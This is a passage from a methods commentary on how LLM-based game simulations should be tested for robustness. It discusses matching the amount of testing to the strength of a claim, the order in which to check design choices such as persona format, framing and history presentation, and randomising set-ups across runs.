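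Ye and colleagues reply that the amount of testing should match the claim. A study that only explores a possibility needs to show that its result isn't a fluke of one prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs more testing, and advice to policymakers needs the most. They recommend starting with the design choices most closely related to the claim, testing a wide range of options for each, including several families of models before generalising, and stating what remains untested.

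Their advice on what to check first is less reliable. For claims about cooperation, they suggest checking persona format and framing before the presentation of the history, because they argue that the history affects only what a player recalls. That order fits their ten-round games. But the presentation of the history had a very large effect in the route-choice game, so a researcher who followed the same order there would have left the most important check until last.

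Random assignment can help answer the second of the three questions with no more calls than a single-prompt study. A researcher can draw the persona format, framing and history format at random for each of the 30 games, and use the same 30 combinations for every model. The average then covers a range of set-ups. Affonso does something similar with option labels. Thirty runs are too few to show which choice caused the variation, but a wide spread between runs would be a reason to test the most likely causes separately.
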